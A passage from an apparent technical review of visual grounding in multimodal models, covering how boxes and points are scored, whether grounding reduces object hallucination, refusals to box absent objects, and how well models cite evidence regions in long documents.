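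This charitable reading fails when objects are small and close together. If a model is asked for the left of two touching cups, each 6% of the image wide, the shifted box has an IoU of 0.20 with the left cup and 0.50 with the right. The box passes the test for the wrong cup, and a reader couldn't tell from the picture that the model had found the correct one and misplaced the box.

An auditor who knows about a constant shift can subtract it, but removing the shift raised Qwen3.5's main score only from 3.8 to 8.6. Most of its errors must have some other cause, and Hodan and colleagues consider the low score mostly genuine. If the shift were the model's only fault, it would score well above 3.8 on objects 20% wide, because a perfect box shifted by 4% would still pass at four of the ten thresholds.

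### Scoring boxes and points

A point usually counts as correct if it falls within the object's outline. By that test, the centre of the shifted box around a cup 10% of the image wide would pass. The same estimate of the cup's position can therefore count as a miss as a box but a hit as a point, so one model's accuracy with points can't be compared directly with another's accuracy with boxes.

*Point-It-Out* (2025), a benchmark for models that might guide robots, calls the usual point test biased. One source of bias is that large objects are easy to hit. If a van fills half the picture, a random point has an even chance of landing on it, while a box has to get all four sides about right. The test can also accept a wrong choice. If a model asked to find "the man on the left" picks out the phone in his hand instead, its point may still lie inside the region that annotators marked as the man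 and count as correct.

When a box is converted to a point by taking its centre, the point can miss the object even if the box is perfect. For example, the centre of a box around a ring falls in the hole. In BOP-Refer, the boxes include hidden parts of objects, so the centre may lie on whatever is in front.

*Point-It-Out* contains 501 questions about images of homes, kitchens, roads and robots, with an outline drawn around each correct answer. It scores both boxes and points with a modified IoU that allows for the poor fit between a rectangle and an irregular shape. Under standard IoU, a perfect box around a diagonal pencil would score close to zero against the pencil's outline.

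Models also tend to be better at one format than the other. Molmo was good at points but struggled with boxes, while GPT-4o produced boxes more easily than points. A low score can therefore mean that the tester asked for the model's weaker format. Every model in *Point-It-Out* did clearly worse when it had to find part of an object, such as the handle of a cup, and even Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL scored below 0.5 out of 1 on parts. This weakness matters because the evidence for an answer is often part of something, such as the needle on a dial or one cell in a table. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

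An auditor checking a photograph of separate objects needs to know whether the mark singles out the right one, and the point test comes closer to measuring that. On a document page, the extent of the marked region matters more, because a point in the middle of a paragraph doesn't show whether the evidence is one word, one sentence or the whole paragraph.

### How well is the true location known?

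All these scores measure agreement with the annotated box, which may itself be wrong. Hodan and colleagues cite an audit by Chen and colleagues (not the Shikra group) that found labelling errors in up to 24% of cases in the RefCOCO datasets. If the annotated box surrounds the wrong cup, a model that finds the right cup is scored as a miss.

That error rate is hard to reconcile with Qwen3-VL's average of 92%. Perhaps many of the errors leave the right box unchanged, as a misspelt phrase would. Or perhaps models trained on these datasets learned to repeat some of the annotators' mistakes, and part of their score comes from matching those mistakes. Either way, a gap of one or two points between models at this level means very little.

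The boxes in BOP-Refer avoid most drawing errors because software computes them from measured positions, but the phrases can still be faulty. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected candidate phrases most often because they fitted more than one object, which accounted for 27.7% of rejections. Phrases rejected for this reason made up about one in ten of all those that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, although both models had a list of the annotated objects and their positions while writing. An ambiguous phrase has no single true location, even if the objects are measured exactly. Human reviewers were meant to catch the ambiguous phrases that remained.

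Documents are harder still because the evidence for an answer in a contract or a financial table doesn't have clear edges, as a cup does. Careful people might mark where a report gives the 2024 revenue in different ways. One might box the cell with the figure, another the whole row, and a third the row and the column headings. The first two boxes would both be correct, but if the row had five equal cells, their IoU would be only 0.2.

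Annotators in ViDoRe V3 had an average IoU of only 0.50 with each other, which Ma and colleagues explain by noting that some boxed much larger units than others. Because 0.50 is also the usual threshold for counting a box as correct, one annotator's box would often fail when scored against another's. A model could hardly be expected to match these boxes better than the annotators matched each other, and if it scored 60%, for example, it might be drawing poor boxes or just choosing larger or smaller units than the annotators did.

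Ma and colleagues dealt with this in their own benchmark, CiteVQA, by not letting annotators choose the boundaries of the boxes. Software first divides each page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and images, and each annotated box surrounds a whole element. This makes the boxes consistent across questions, but also coarser. If the evidence is one cell, the annotated box may surround the entire table, and a model that boxes only the cell gets a low IoU even though its citation is more precise.

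## Does asking for boxes stop models describing things that are not there?

The tests of location accuracy ask for objects that are in the picture. Multimodal models also describe objects that aren't, which researchers call object hallucination. In 2023, several groups suggested that grounding would reduce it. A model has to find a cup to put a box around it, so training a model to box objects, or requiring it to box each one it mentions, should make it less likely to invent objects.

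### The early evidence

Much of the early evidence came from POPE, a test of yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are absent. The testers choose these objects in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from objects that often appear alongside things in the picture ("adversarial"). An absent fork, for example, is a hard case if the picture shows a plate and a knife.

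LLaVA, which could not write coordinates, answered "yes" about 99% of the time and so scored about 50%. Ferret scored 90.2% on the random questions, 84.9% on the popular ones and 82.4% on the adversarial ones. Shikra scored 86.9%, 84.0% and 83.1% respectively.

Haoxuan You and colleagues credit Ferret's result to its detailed spatial training and to 95,000 examples about present and absent objects. For some of these, they picked a kind of object that was missing from the image. For others, they had ChatGPT and GPT-4 replace something in the image with a misleading alternative, such as "woman" for "man" or "yellow" for "blue". But they phrased these examples as "Is there a … in the image?", as POPE does. Because Ferret was trained on questions phrased like the test's, its score is little evidence of whether the boxes helped.

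Shikra did about as well without such examples, which is slightly better evidence that boxes help. However, InstructBLIP, which could not write coordinates either, scored 88.6% on the random questions and 82.8% on the popular ones. It fell well behind only on the adversarial questions, where it scored 72.1%, and the models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to boxes.

Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. They trained three versions of Shikra on this dataset alone. The version that answered directly was right 88.07% of the time. The version that reasoned in words first did worse, at 80.68%. The third version also reasoned first but wrote a point for each object it mentioned, and it reached 93.97%.

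Chen and colleagues took this to mean that training with positions suppresses hallucination, but they counted correct answers, not invented objects. The points may instead have improved the answers by helping the model keep track of which shapes it had already considered. The experiment is good evidence that writing points before an answer can improve the answer, but weak evidence that it stops a model from inventing objects.

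### A test on open captions

In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) raised two objections to the early evidence. First, it relied on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs that most of these models had also trained on, so the tests probably underestimated how much the models invent in other images. Second, it used yes/no questions, which are a poor test of what models invent in open descriptions. A model may correctly answer that an image contains no fork and still mention one in a caption.

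They therefore trained their own models, changing only the grounding data. They used three language models, Vicuna 1.5 7B, Llama-3 8B and Phi-3-mini, and built a fourth model from Vicuna with a different adapter. The basic training consisted of 400,000 short captions, 23,000 long ones and 170,000 yes/no questions. To this they added one or both of two grounding tasks:

- **Referring expressions**: 640,000 examples in which the model writes a box for a description, or a description for a box.
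- **Grounded captions**: 150,000 captions with a box for each object mentioned.

The models did learn to ground phrases in the image. After training on both tasks, the three with the standard adapter boxed the right object for 72% to 74% of the expressions in RefCOCO.

Geigle and colleagues used two measures of how often captions describe things that are not in the image. The first, CHAIR, is the percentage of objects mentioned in captions that annotators did not mark in the image. The original CHAIR matches exact words from a list of 80 kinds of object, so Geigle and colleagues matched objects by meaning instead to cover more kinds. The second measure, FaithScore, uses one language model to split a caption into simple statements and another model to check each statement against the image.

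They tested on MSCOCO and on Objects365, which has 365 kinds of object and was not used in training. CHAIR, where lower is better, was between 3% and 5% on MSCOCO and between 12% and 17% on Objects365. Some of this difference may come from the longer list of objects, but it fits their first objection. The table gives the CHAIR scores on Objects365.

| Model | Short captions, no grounding | Short captions, both tasks | Long captions, no grounding | Long captions, both tasks |
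|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5% | 12.5% | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3 | 13.0% | 12.3% | 27.2% | 27.7% |
| Vicuna | 12.4% | 12.6% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Vicuna, other adapter | 15.8% | 16.7% | 31.5% | 35.1% |

Geigle and colleagues concluded that grounding had little to no effect. Llama-3's CHAIR score improved, but its FaithScore for short captions got slightly worse, from 88.7% to 88.0%, so it isn't a clear exception. The paper gives only one result for each version, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

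On yes/no questions, they found no consistent improvement either. In their figures, training on referring expressions alone lowered accuracy on the random questions and raised it on the adversarial ones, for all four models and all three sets of questions. On questions about objects outside MSCOCO's list, for example, Llama-3 fell from 78.5% to 70.5% on the random questions and rose from 58.2% to 64.6% on the adversarial ones. Perhaps the training only made the models less likely to answer "yes", without making them any better at recognizing objects. They would then get more questions wrong about objects that are present and fewer wrong about objects that are absent, with the largest drop in errors when the absent object is a plausible one.

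### The woman who gets a box

Geigle and colleagues also tested whether it helps to ask for boxes while the model writes, by prompting the models trained on grounded captions to describe an image and "include the bounding box coordinates for every mentioned object". On Objects365, CHAIR averaged about 1.1 percentage points lower for these captions than for the same models' ordinary ones. On MSCOCO, it rose about as often as it fell. The captions with boxes also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the image, so some of the small gain may come from describing less.

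In one of their examples, asking for boxes did not stop the Vicuna model from inventing a woman who was not in the picture. It wrote "An artistic painting of a woman with a vase" and drew a box for her. It had also invented her when it was not asked for boxes. In another picture, the model drew a box around a rhinoceros and labelled it as a second elephant. In a third, it drew a box around an apple correctly but wrongly described the apple as peeled.

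The way models learn to write boxes may help explain the invented woman. In the grounding data, every phrase that calls for a box has one, so the model learns to follow "a woman" with coordinates and gets no practice with images where no woman is present. If the box comes after the noun, as in Ferret's answers, the model has also already written "a woman" before it has to locate her.

The study has limits that matter for newer models. Geigle and colleagues trained each model for two to four days on a single graphics card, with less data than most developers use, and they say an effect might appear with more grounding data. Their automatic measures also produce errors.

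### The case for a grounding module

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *PostAlign* that grounding does reduce hallucination. Their model writes a special token that stands for a location, rather than coordinates as text, and a separate decoder turns the vector for that token into an outline and a box. The decoder uses features from SAM, a model for outlining objects. The model learns to write a rejection token when the object is absent, and this token produces no outline or box. The location or rejection token comes before the final answer, so it can influence that answer.

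This raised the POPE accuracy of the smaller of two versions of LLaVA-1.5 from 83.3% to 86.6% on the random questions and from 78.2% to 82.3% on the adversarial ones. The larger version gained 3.5 points on the random questions and 6.4 on the adversarial ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried boxes written as text, using much the same two tasks as Geigle and colleagues. The smaller model's scores on the three kinds of POPE question rose by 1.6, 1.8 and 2.4 points. In Geigle and colleagues' earlier study, Vicuna had gained 1.0, 2.1 and 1.0 points on the MSCOCO questions. The two groups' results roughly agree where they tested the same thing, though Vicuna's gains mostly disappeared on objects outside MSCOCO's list.

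The larger gains in *PostAlign* come from a different design, in which the model can write a rejection token as well as produce outlines and boxes. On questions with a false premise in the HaloQuest benchmark, such as "What breed of dog is in the image?" for a picture without a dog, the model scored 2.0 out of 100 with no grounding module, 9.9 with outlines and boxes, and 33.2 once it could also write the rejection token. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from learning to reject. On questions about things that are present but hard to make out, the outlines and boxes contributed more than rejection did. They raised the score from 23.5 to 33.9, and adding rejection raised it to 38.3.

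Differences in task also explain part of the conflict. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes unsupported objects in captions, yes/no questions about whether an object exists, and questions that take an absent object for granted, where the model has to notice the problem without being asked about it. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of question, but they did not measure invented objects in open captions, where Geigle and colleagues found so little effect. Wu's results therefore don't show that a grounding module would have kept the woman out of the painting's caption.

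Another result from *PostAlign* suggests why locating objects may not be enough. Wu and colleagues had a model describe 500 MSCOCO images, and it hallucinated in 74.2% of cases. When they removed the images, 89.2% of those cases still contained hallucinations. If hallucinations come mainly from which words usually appear together, training a model to locate real objects does not directly correct them.

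### When the right answer is no box

The simplest test is to ask a model to locate an object that isn't in the image and see whether it draws a box anyway. Most training gives the model little reason to answer "none" instead. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, point out that if the requested object is always present, that answer is always wrong, whereas even a random box is occasionally right.

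Yang and colleagues measured how often models refuse on two datasets. FineCops-Ref contains phrases and images that its makers altered so that nothing in the image matches the phrase, and gRefCOCO contains phrases that may match one object, several or none. The table shows the percentage of requests for absent objects that each model refused. Ranges show the spread of results across the three parts of gRefCOCO, and the last two rows show models that the team trained to refuse.

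| Model | FineCops-Ref | gRefCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Ferret-7B | Not reported | 43.8–48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.3 | 3.4–6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.3 | 70.2–77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.6 | 56.5–66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to refuse | 61.1 | 62.3–71.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained to refuse | 71.3 | 78.4–85.3 |

A quarter of the requests in FineCops-Ref are for absent objects. In every 100 requests with that mix, Qwen2.5-VL would draw about 24 boxes for absent objects, and the small Qwen3-VL about 10. Ferret refused requests for absent objects far more often than the newer Qwen2.5-VL, possibly because it was trained on such requests. The largest Qwen3-VL refused less often than the small one on every part of the test, so a bigger model is not necessarily better at this.

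Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found much lower refusal rates in *GroundingME*. Of their 1,005 requests, 201 describe an object that is not in the image, and most of the 25 models they tested refused none of these. Larger models did not solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0%, although a smaller model from the same family refused more than half of the requests for absent objects in the other study.

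Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the type of absence tested. In *GroundingME*, annotators wrote a small error about an object's appearance, parts, text or state into an otherwise accurate description. Its descriptions have a median length of 40 words, and its scenes usually contain several similar objects. In FineCops-Ref, about a third of the alterations change the object itself. Differences in the prompts may also have affected how readily the models refused.

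On the party table, the easy case would be a request for a teapot when there is none, and the hard case would be a request for "the green cup left of the lamp" when that cup is red. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) notes that changing an attribute this way leaves the same kind of object in the picture, so checking for a cup will not catch the mismatch. A person might well point to the red cup too, assuming the speaker got the colour wrong, but would probably mention the error, whereas a box alone does not show it.

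Li and colleagues got some refusals by letting models reason before answering. They also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg with added examples that refer to absent objects, and its refusal rate on their benchmark rose from 0% to 27.9%.

### The cost of refusing

Training can easily make a model refuse too often. After Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL ordinary training on 1,000 present and 1,000 absent objects, it refused to box 95.4% of the absent objects in FineCops-Ref, but its accuracy on present objects fell from 73.6% to 30.1%. Writing "none" is much easier than placing a box, so the model learned to do it indiscriminately.

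Yang and colleagues' method uses reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same request. At first, Qwen2.5-VL almost always drew a box for an absent object, so all its answers earned zero and there was nothing to reinforce. They therefore forced a refusal whenever none of the answers contained one. When the object was present, a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 earned 1 point, a worse box earned 0 and a refusal lost 1 point. They gave absent objects half the weight. A second stage rewarded the model for explaining what didn't match. After both stages, the model refused to box 61.1% of absent objects and correctly boxed 69.6% of present ones.

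This training barely changed the POPE score, which went from 83.6% to 83.7%. Answering "no" when asked whether an object exists therefore seems to be a largely separate skill from declining to box an absent object. A good POPE score, like those reported for Ferret and Shikra, is a poor guide to how a model will respond when asked to box something that isn't there.

Neither study tested the late-2026 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that did best on BOP-Refer. An auditor using one of these models can estimate its refusal rate by asking it to locate objects known to be absent, including near misses such as the green cup.

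## How often does a right answer come with a wrong box?

When a model answers a question and draws a box around its evidence, it can get the answer right and the box wrong, or the reverse. An auditor can judge answers by their boxes only if the two are wrong in the same cases.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and draws a box with each answer. This table sorts the cases, with invented counts:

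| | Right box | Wrong box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 30 right answers with a wrong box are what Ma and colleagues call attribution hallucinations. In the 10 cases with a right box but a wrong answer, the model might have found the correct cup and misjudged its colour.

An auditor who rejects every answer with a wrong box catches 20 of the 30 wrong answers but also discards 30 right ones. Of the 50 answers left, 80% are right, compared with 70% of the original 100. Losing half the answers for that gain in accuracy could be worthwhile for drug doses but not for photo captions. These figures hold only if the auditor can tell which boxes are wrong.

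The gain is small because right boxes and right answers are only weakly related in this example. If they were independent, 35 of the 50 right boxes (70%) would come with a right answer, compared with the actual 40.

*Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the *PostAlign* group) reduces such a table to a single number, answer-grounding consistency. This is the number of cases where both the answer and the box are right, divided by the number where at least one is right. Here it is 40 / (40 + 30 + 10) = 40/80, or 50%.

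Consistency is the share of right answers that come with a right box. Despite its name, it doesn't test whether the box and the answer agree with each other. If the model answers "blue" and boxes the blue cup on the right, the two agree, but both are wrong, so the case isn't counted. A low score can also mean that a model draws poor boxes. If 70% of its answers and 10% of its boxes are right, its consistency can't exceed 10/70, or about 14%, even if every right box comes with a right answer.

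### Answer first or box first

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on 994 questions about photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset that labels objects and the relations between them. They chained these relations, so a question might be about the colour of a figurine next to the mouse near the keyboard. An answer counted as right if its text matched the expected answer, and a box counted as right if its IoU with the annotated box was above 0.5.

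Most of the models did not readily give an answer and a box together, so the researchers tried two prompts. With the answer-first prompt, they asked the question and then requested the box in a later turn. With the box-first prompt, they reversed the order. The table shows results for half of the models, as percentages averaged over three kinds of question.

| Model | Answers right, answer first | Boxes right, answer first | Consistency, answer first | Answers right, box first | Boxes right, box first | Consistency, box first |
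|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 70.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 59.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 75.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 72.8 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0 | 47.2 | 42.2 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 48.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1 | 64.3 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 72.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 9.6 | 75.4 | 9.7 |

Consistency did not rise reliably with model size, and the largest Qwen and InternVL models were less consistent than smaller ones from the same families. The low LLaVA scores mostly reflect poor boxes. With 70.0% of answers right but only 9.8% of boxes right, few right answers could have come with a right box.

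The last row is the oddest. With the box first, Qwen2.5-VL-72B boxed the right object three times out of four but answered under 10% of the questions correctly. It scored only 23.3% on yes/no questions, where guessing would get about half, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. With the answer first, its answers were fine, but only 39.6% of its boxes were right. So a wrong box drawn after an answer doesn't prove that the model can't find the object.

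The published percentages also make it possible to recover all four cells for each kind of question. Let *A* be the number of right answers, *G* the number of right boxes and *b* the number of cases with both right. Adding *A* and *G* counts those *b* cases twice, so the consistency is *C* = *b* / (*A* + *G* − *b*), which rearranges to *b* = *C*(*A* + *G*) / (1 + *C*). For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most consistent of the 12 models with the answer first, this gives:

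| Kind of question | Both right | Only the answer | Only the box | Neither | Answers right when the box is right | Answers right when the box is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, such as a colour | 251 | 87 | 82 | 39 | 75% | 69% |
| Yes/no | 101 | 80 | 15 | 10 | 87% | 89% |
| Name the object | 149 | 41 | 62 | 77 | 71% | 35% |

Of the model's 709 right answers, 208 (29%) came with a wrong box. Rejecting every answer with a wrong box would have caught 126 of the 285 wrong answers.

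The effect of a wrong box depends heavily on the type of question. When the model had to name an object, its answer was half as likely to be right if the box was wrong. A wrong box made little difference for questions about attributes and none for yes/no questions. This may be because a model can often guess a colour or a "yes" from the rest of the scene, but can hardly name an object it hasn't found. Some answers marked wrong despite a right box may actually be correct, because text matching would presumably reject "label" when the expected answer is "tag".

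Wu and colleagues also trained two LLaVA models on 23,028 examples that reach the answer through a series of steps, most of them with a box. The larger model's consistency rose from 13.1% to 61.8%. Most of this gain seems to come from better boxes, since right boxes rose from 12.7% to 67.1% and right answers only from 70.6% to 76.4%. Wu and colleagues, however, give more credit to better visual understanding.

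The same calculation gives a similar pattern for the trained model. On attribute questions, 77% of answers with a right box were right, compared with 70% of those with a wrong box. On yes/no questions, the figures were 91% and 89%. Training produced far more right boxes, but a wrong box was still only weak evidence of a wrong answer, except when the task was to name the object.

### Citing evidence in long documents

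In May 2026, Ma and colleagues used CiteVQA to run a larger test on documents. CiteVQA has 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs from seven fields, including finance, law and medicine. For each question, the model receives one or more whole documents and must cite the page and box of every paragraph, table or figure it relies on.

To build the questions, a layout parser split the pages into elements, a model grouped related elements, and another step turned each group into a question and answer. A strong model then had to answer each question from those elements alone, which showed that they were sufficient. The researchers also gave each question to Qwen3-VL-235B without any document and dropped the ones it could answer from general knowledge.

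To find out which elements were necessary, they masked one at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they labeled the masked element "crucial evidence". They dropped a question if no single element was crucial. This method misses repeated information. If two of the gathered elements both give the revenue, the model can still answer when either one is hidden, so neither counts as crucial. Masking also shows what the checking model needed, which may differ from what a tested model used.

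The main measure, strict attributed accuracy, is the percentage of questions that pass on both the answer and the evidence:

- **Answer**: a judge model gives it at least 4 out of 5.
- **Evidence**: the boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements at an IoU of 0.5 or more, or the judge gives the cited regions at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

If a question has two crucial elements and the model boxes only one, the 50% match is too low to pass unless the judge accepts the cited regions. The judge's assessment gives credit for good evidence that the annotations missed. The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the 20 models tested. On 200 samples, its average scores for two of the other models were within 0.16 points of the human experts' averages.

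| Model | Answer score | Crucial pages cited | Crucial elements boxed | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 90.3 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

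GPT-5.4 had the best answers of all 20 models but passed the joint test on only 59.0% of questions. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, passed on 22.5%. Subtracting a model's joint pass rate from its answer score gives only a rough idea of how many right answers had bad evidence, because the answer score is the judge's average mark scaled to 100, not the percentage of right answers.

In one case, GPT-5.4 was asked for the hourly rates of two job roles in each optional extension year of a contract. It gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead, but boxed a different price table in which that rate is $145. A reader who checked the box would conclude that the answer was wrong.

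### Wrong evidence or bad coordinates?

Ma and colleagues anticipated the objection that their test mainly measures how neatly a model draws boxes, so they sorted each model's failures by cause. If the answer was right and a box was on the right page, they measured the box's overlap with the crucial evidence both by IoU and by dividing the shared area by the area of the smaller box. A box around one cell of the right table scores 1 on the second measure, so it counts as imprecise rather than as a wrong element. A box counts as a wrong element only if its IoU is below 0.3 and its score on the second measure is below 0.5.

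Imprecise boxes caused 1% to 5% of the failures. Citations of the wrong page or element caused 35% to 52%, and in the rest the answer was wrong. Ma and colleagues conclude that models do cite the wrong evidence.

That doesn't quite follow. A model might identify the right paragraph but write coordinates that land two paragraphs further down, which this sorting would record as a wrong element. The wrong-page category also includes responses with no box, and a missing box can't mislead a reader the way a wrong one can.

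GPT-5.4's wrong boxes may come from trouble producing accurate coordinates. On CiteVQA, it usually cited the right page but boxed only 31% of the crucial elements. Its boxes were also among the worst on BOP-Refer, even though the prompt told it what to find. Later GPT models did far better on BOP-Refer, so newer models could do considerably better on CiteVQA too.

Image resolution explains some of the gap between open and closed models. The Gemini models read the PDFs directly, while most open models received pages shrunk to at most 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Halving the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B lowered its answer score from 72.3 to 66.8 and nearly halved its joint score, from 22.5 to 11.8. But Qwen3.6-Plus received full-size pages and still had a joint score of only 17.5, so resolution can't explain the whole gap.

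### Quoting instead of pointing

A reply from Aalto University in Finland blames the coordinates. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, gave six open models the same pages and questions in two conditions. In one, the models wrote boxes, using CiteVQA's own prompt. In the other, they copied out the text they relied on and software found the region:

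1. A layout parser splits every page into blocks, such as paragraphs, tables and captions. The typical document had 388.
2. An embedding model, which turns text and images into comparable vectors, computes one vector for each quote and one for a picture of each block.
3. The software pairs each quote with a different block so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It searches the whole document and ignores any page number the model gives.

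The researchers used 719 of CiteVQA's 987 single-document questions, leaving out those whose PDFs they could not obtain or whose annotated evidence they could not verify. Models found at most 8.1% of the crucial elements when they cited evidence by coordinates, and between 25.9% and 46.9% when they quoted it. Switching from coordinates to quotes changed answer scores by no more than 2.3 points for five of the models and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 6.2 points.

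Liu and colleagues also calculated the share of right answers that failed the evidence part of the joint test, which is the most direct measure of attribution hallucination. The share was 82% to 97% with coordinates and 39% to 65% with quotes.

One of their examples shows that a model can choose the right evidence but give the wrong coordinates for it. Asked which programming tool a project used for managing its data, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly and cited the right page, but its two boxes lay entirely below the relevant passage. When the same model quoted its evidence instead, the software used the quote to locate the annotated block almost exactly, with an IoU of 0.98.

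### How much of the gain comes from the model?

Quoting relies on a parser and a search engine, which could find much of the evidence even without the quotes. Liu and colleagues therefore ran several controls. In one, they moved each box the model had written to the block it overlapped most on the cited page. In two others, they ignored the quotes and searched for blocks using either the question alone or the question and the model's answer. These searches returned as many blocks as the model had cited.

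The table shows the percentage of crucial elements found. It covers all 719 responses, including some that the judge failed to score, so a few figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Coordinates | Coordinates moved to a block | Search with question | Search with question and answer | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
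| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

Moving the boxes to the nearest block narrowed the gap but did not close it. This control matters because CiteVQA's annotated boxes and the blocks in the search came from versions of the same parser, MinerU, so a correctly matched quote automatically gets a nearly perfect box. With an independent parser, the results for quotes dropped by about 4 to 6 points, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

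A search with the question alone found more evidence than any of the models did with coordinates, although it used nothing from the model's response except the number of blocks to return. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, it came within 3 points of the quotes, so most of the improvement from coordinates to quotes can't be evidence that these two models could locate the answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the quotes added between 13 and 19 points over the question alone, which is a real contribution from the models.

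Adding the model's answer to the search made the search about as good as quoting, and better for three models. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer contains information about where the evidence is. They are right, but searching for an answer's words will tend to find a passage that agrees with it, whether or not the model relied on that passage.

Writing coordinates is clearly a bottleneck for these open models. Liu and colleagues call the problem "unlearned" rather than unlearnable, since Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview boxed 68.9% of crucial elements in CiteVQA's full set of single-document questions by writing coordinates. Some open models often failed to use the format. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, wrote a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses and often gave page numbers and section titles instead. But the format doesn't explain every failure, because even with quotes, at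 least 39% of right answers lacked adequate evidence.

### Training without annotated boxes

Annotated boxes for long documents are expensive, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to train better citations without them. They used reinforcement learning on 1,584 questions from another dataset, with Qwen3-VL-8B writing eight responses to each. The software matched the quotes to regions, and a judge model compared the answer with the known correct one and looked at pictures of the regions. It gave three scores from 0 to 5: *a* for the answer, *r* for the relevance of the evidence and *c* for how completely it covered what was needed. The reward was:

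(*a* / 5) × (*r* + *c*) / 10

A perfect answer whose evidence scores 4 for relevance and 2 for coverage gets a reward of 1 × (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6. The reward is zero if either the answer is completely wrong or the evidence is worthless. Training then favours the responses with higher rewards than the others in their group of eight.

After training, the model's joint score rose from 22.4 to 33.8, and the share of right answers with inadequate evidence fell from 41.2% to 28.4%. These gains came mainly from citing more regions, an average of 4.6 per response, up from 2.1. Precision, the number of annotated elements found per region cited, fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When the researchers kept only as many of the trained model's citations as it had made before training, it found about 31% of the crucial elements, compared with 39.9% before training.

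On the questions where the trained model cited more regions than before, a separate judge's average relevance score rose from 52.3 to 60.1 out of 100, which suggests that many of the extra citations were useful passages outside the annotations. But an auditor has more than twice as many regions to read, and the result comes from a single training run on one model.

### What happens to an invented quote?

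The matching step always pairs a quote with some block, even if the quoted words appear nowhere in the document. A made-up quote therefore gets a box around a real passage, probably one on the same subject. Someone who sees only the box can't tell that the quote was made up.

Depending on the model, only 15% to 40% of quotes appeared word for word within a single block. Some of the others ran across two blocks, and many were close paraphrases, so a mismatch doesn't mean that the model invented the evidence. The embedding search handles paraphrases much better than a search for matching words does, but because it tolerates different wording, it can also assign a block to a quote that has no source.

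Charts are particularly hard to cite by quotation because a model can quote a caption but not a line or a marker. When asked about the colours and shapes of a chart's markers, Qwen3-VL-8B gave a description of the chart as its quote, and the software matched the description to a heading on the previous page. When the model cited by quoting, its citations covered 38% of the crucial text elements but only 10% of the figures.

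Liu and colleagues suggest withholding citations when the similarity between quote and block is low. For Qwen3.5-27B, keeping only the fifth of citations with the highest similarity raised the share that matched crucial evidence from 30.6% to 43.6%, but more than half of those kept still missed the annotated evidence. Displaying the quote next to the box would be sensible, since readers could then check whether the box contains those words.

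### The right box with a wrong answer

A model can find the right evidence and still answer wrongly. It might box the correct two bars in a chart but add up their values wrongly, or box the right cup but give the colour of the one beside it. An auditor who checks only the location of the box would accept both answers.

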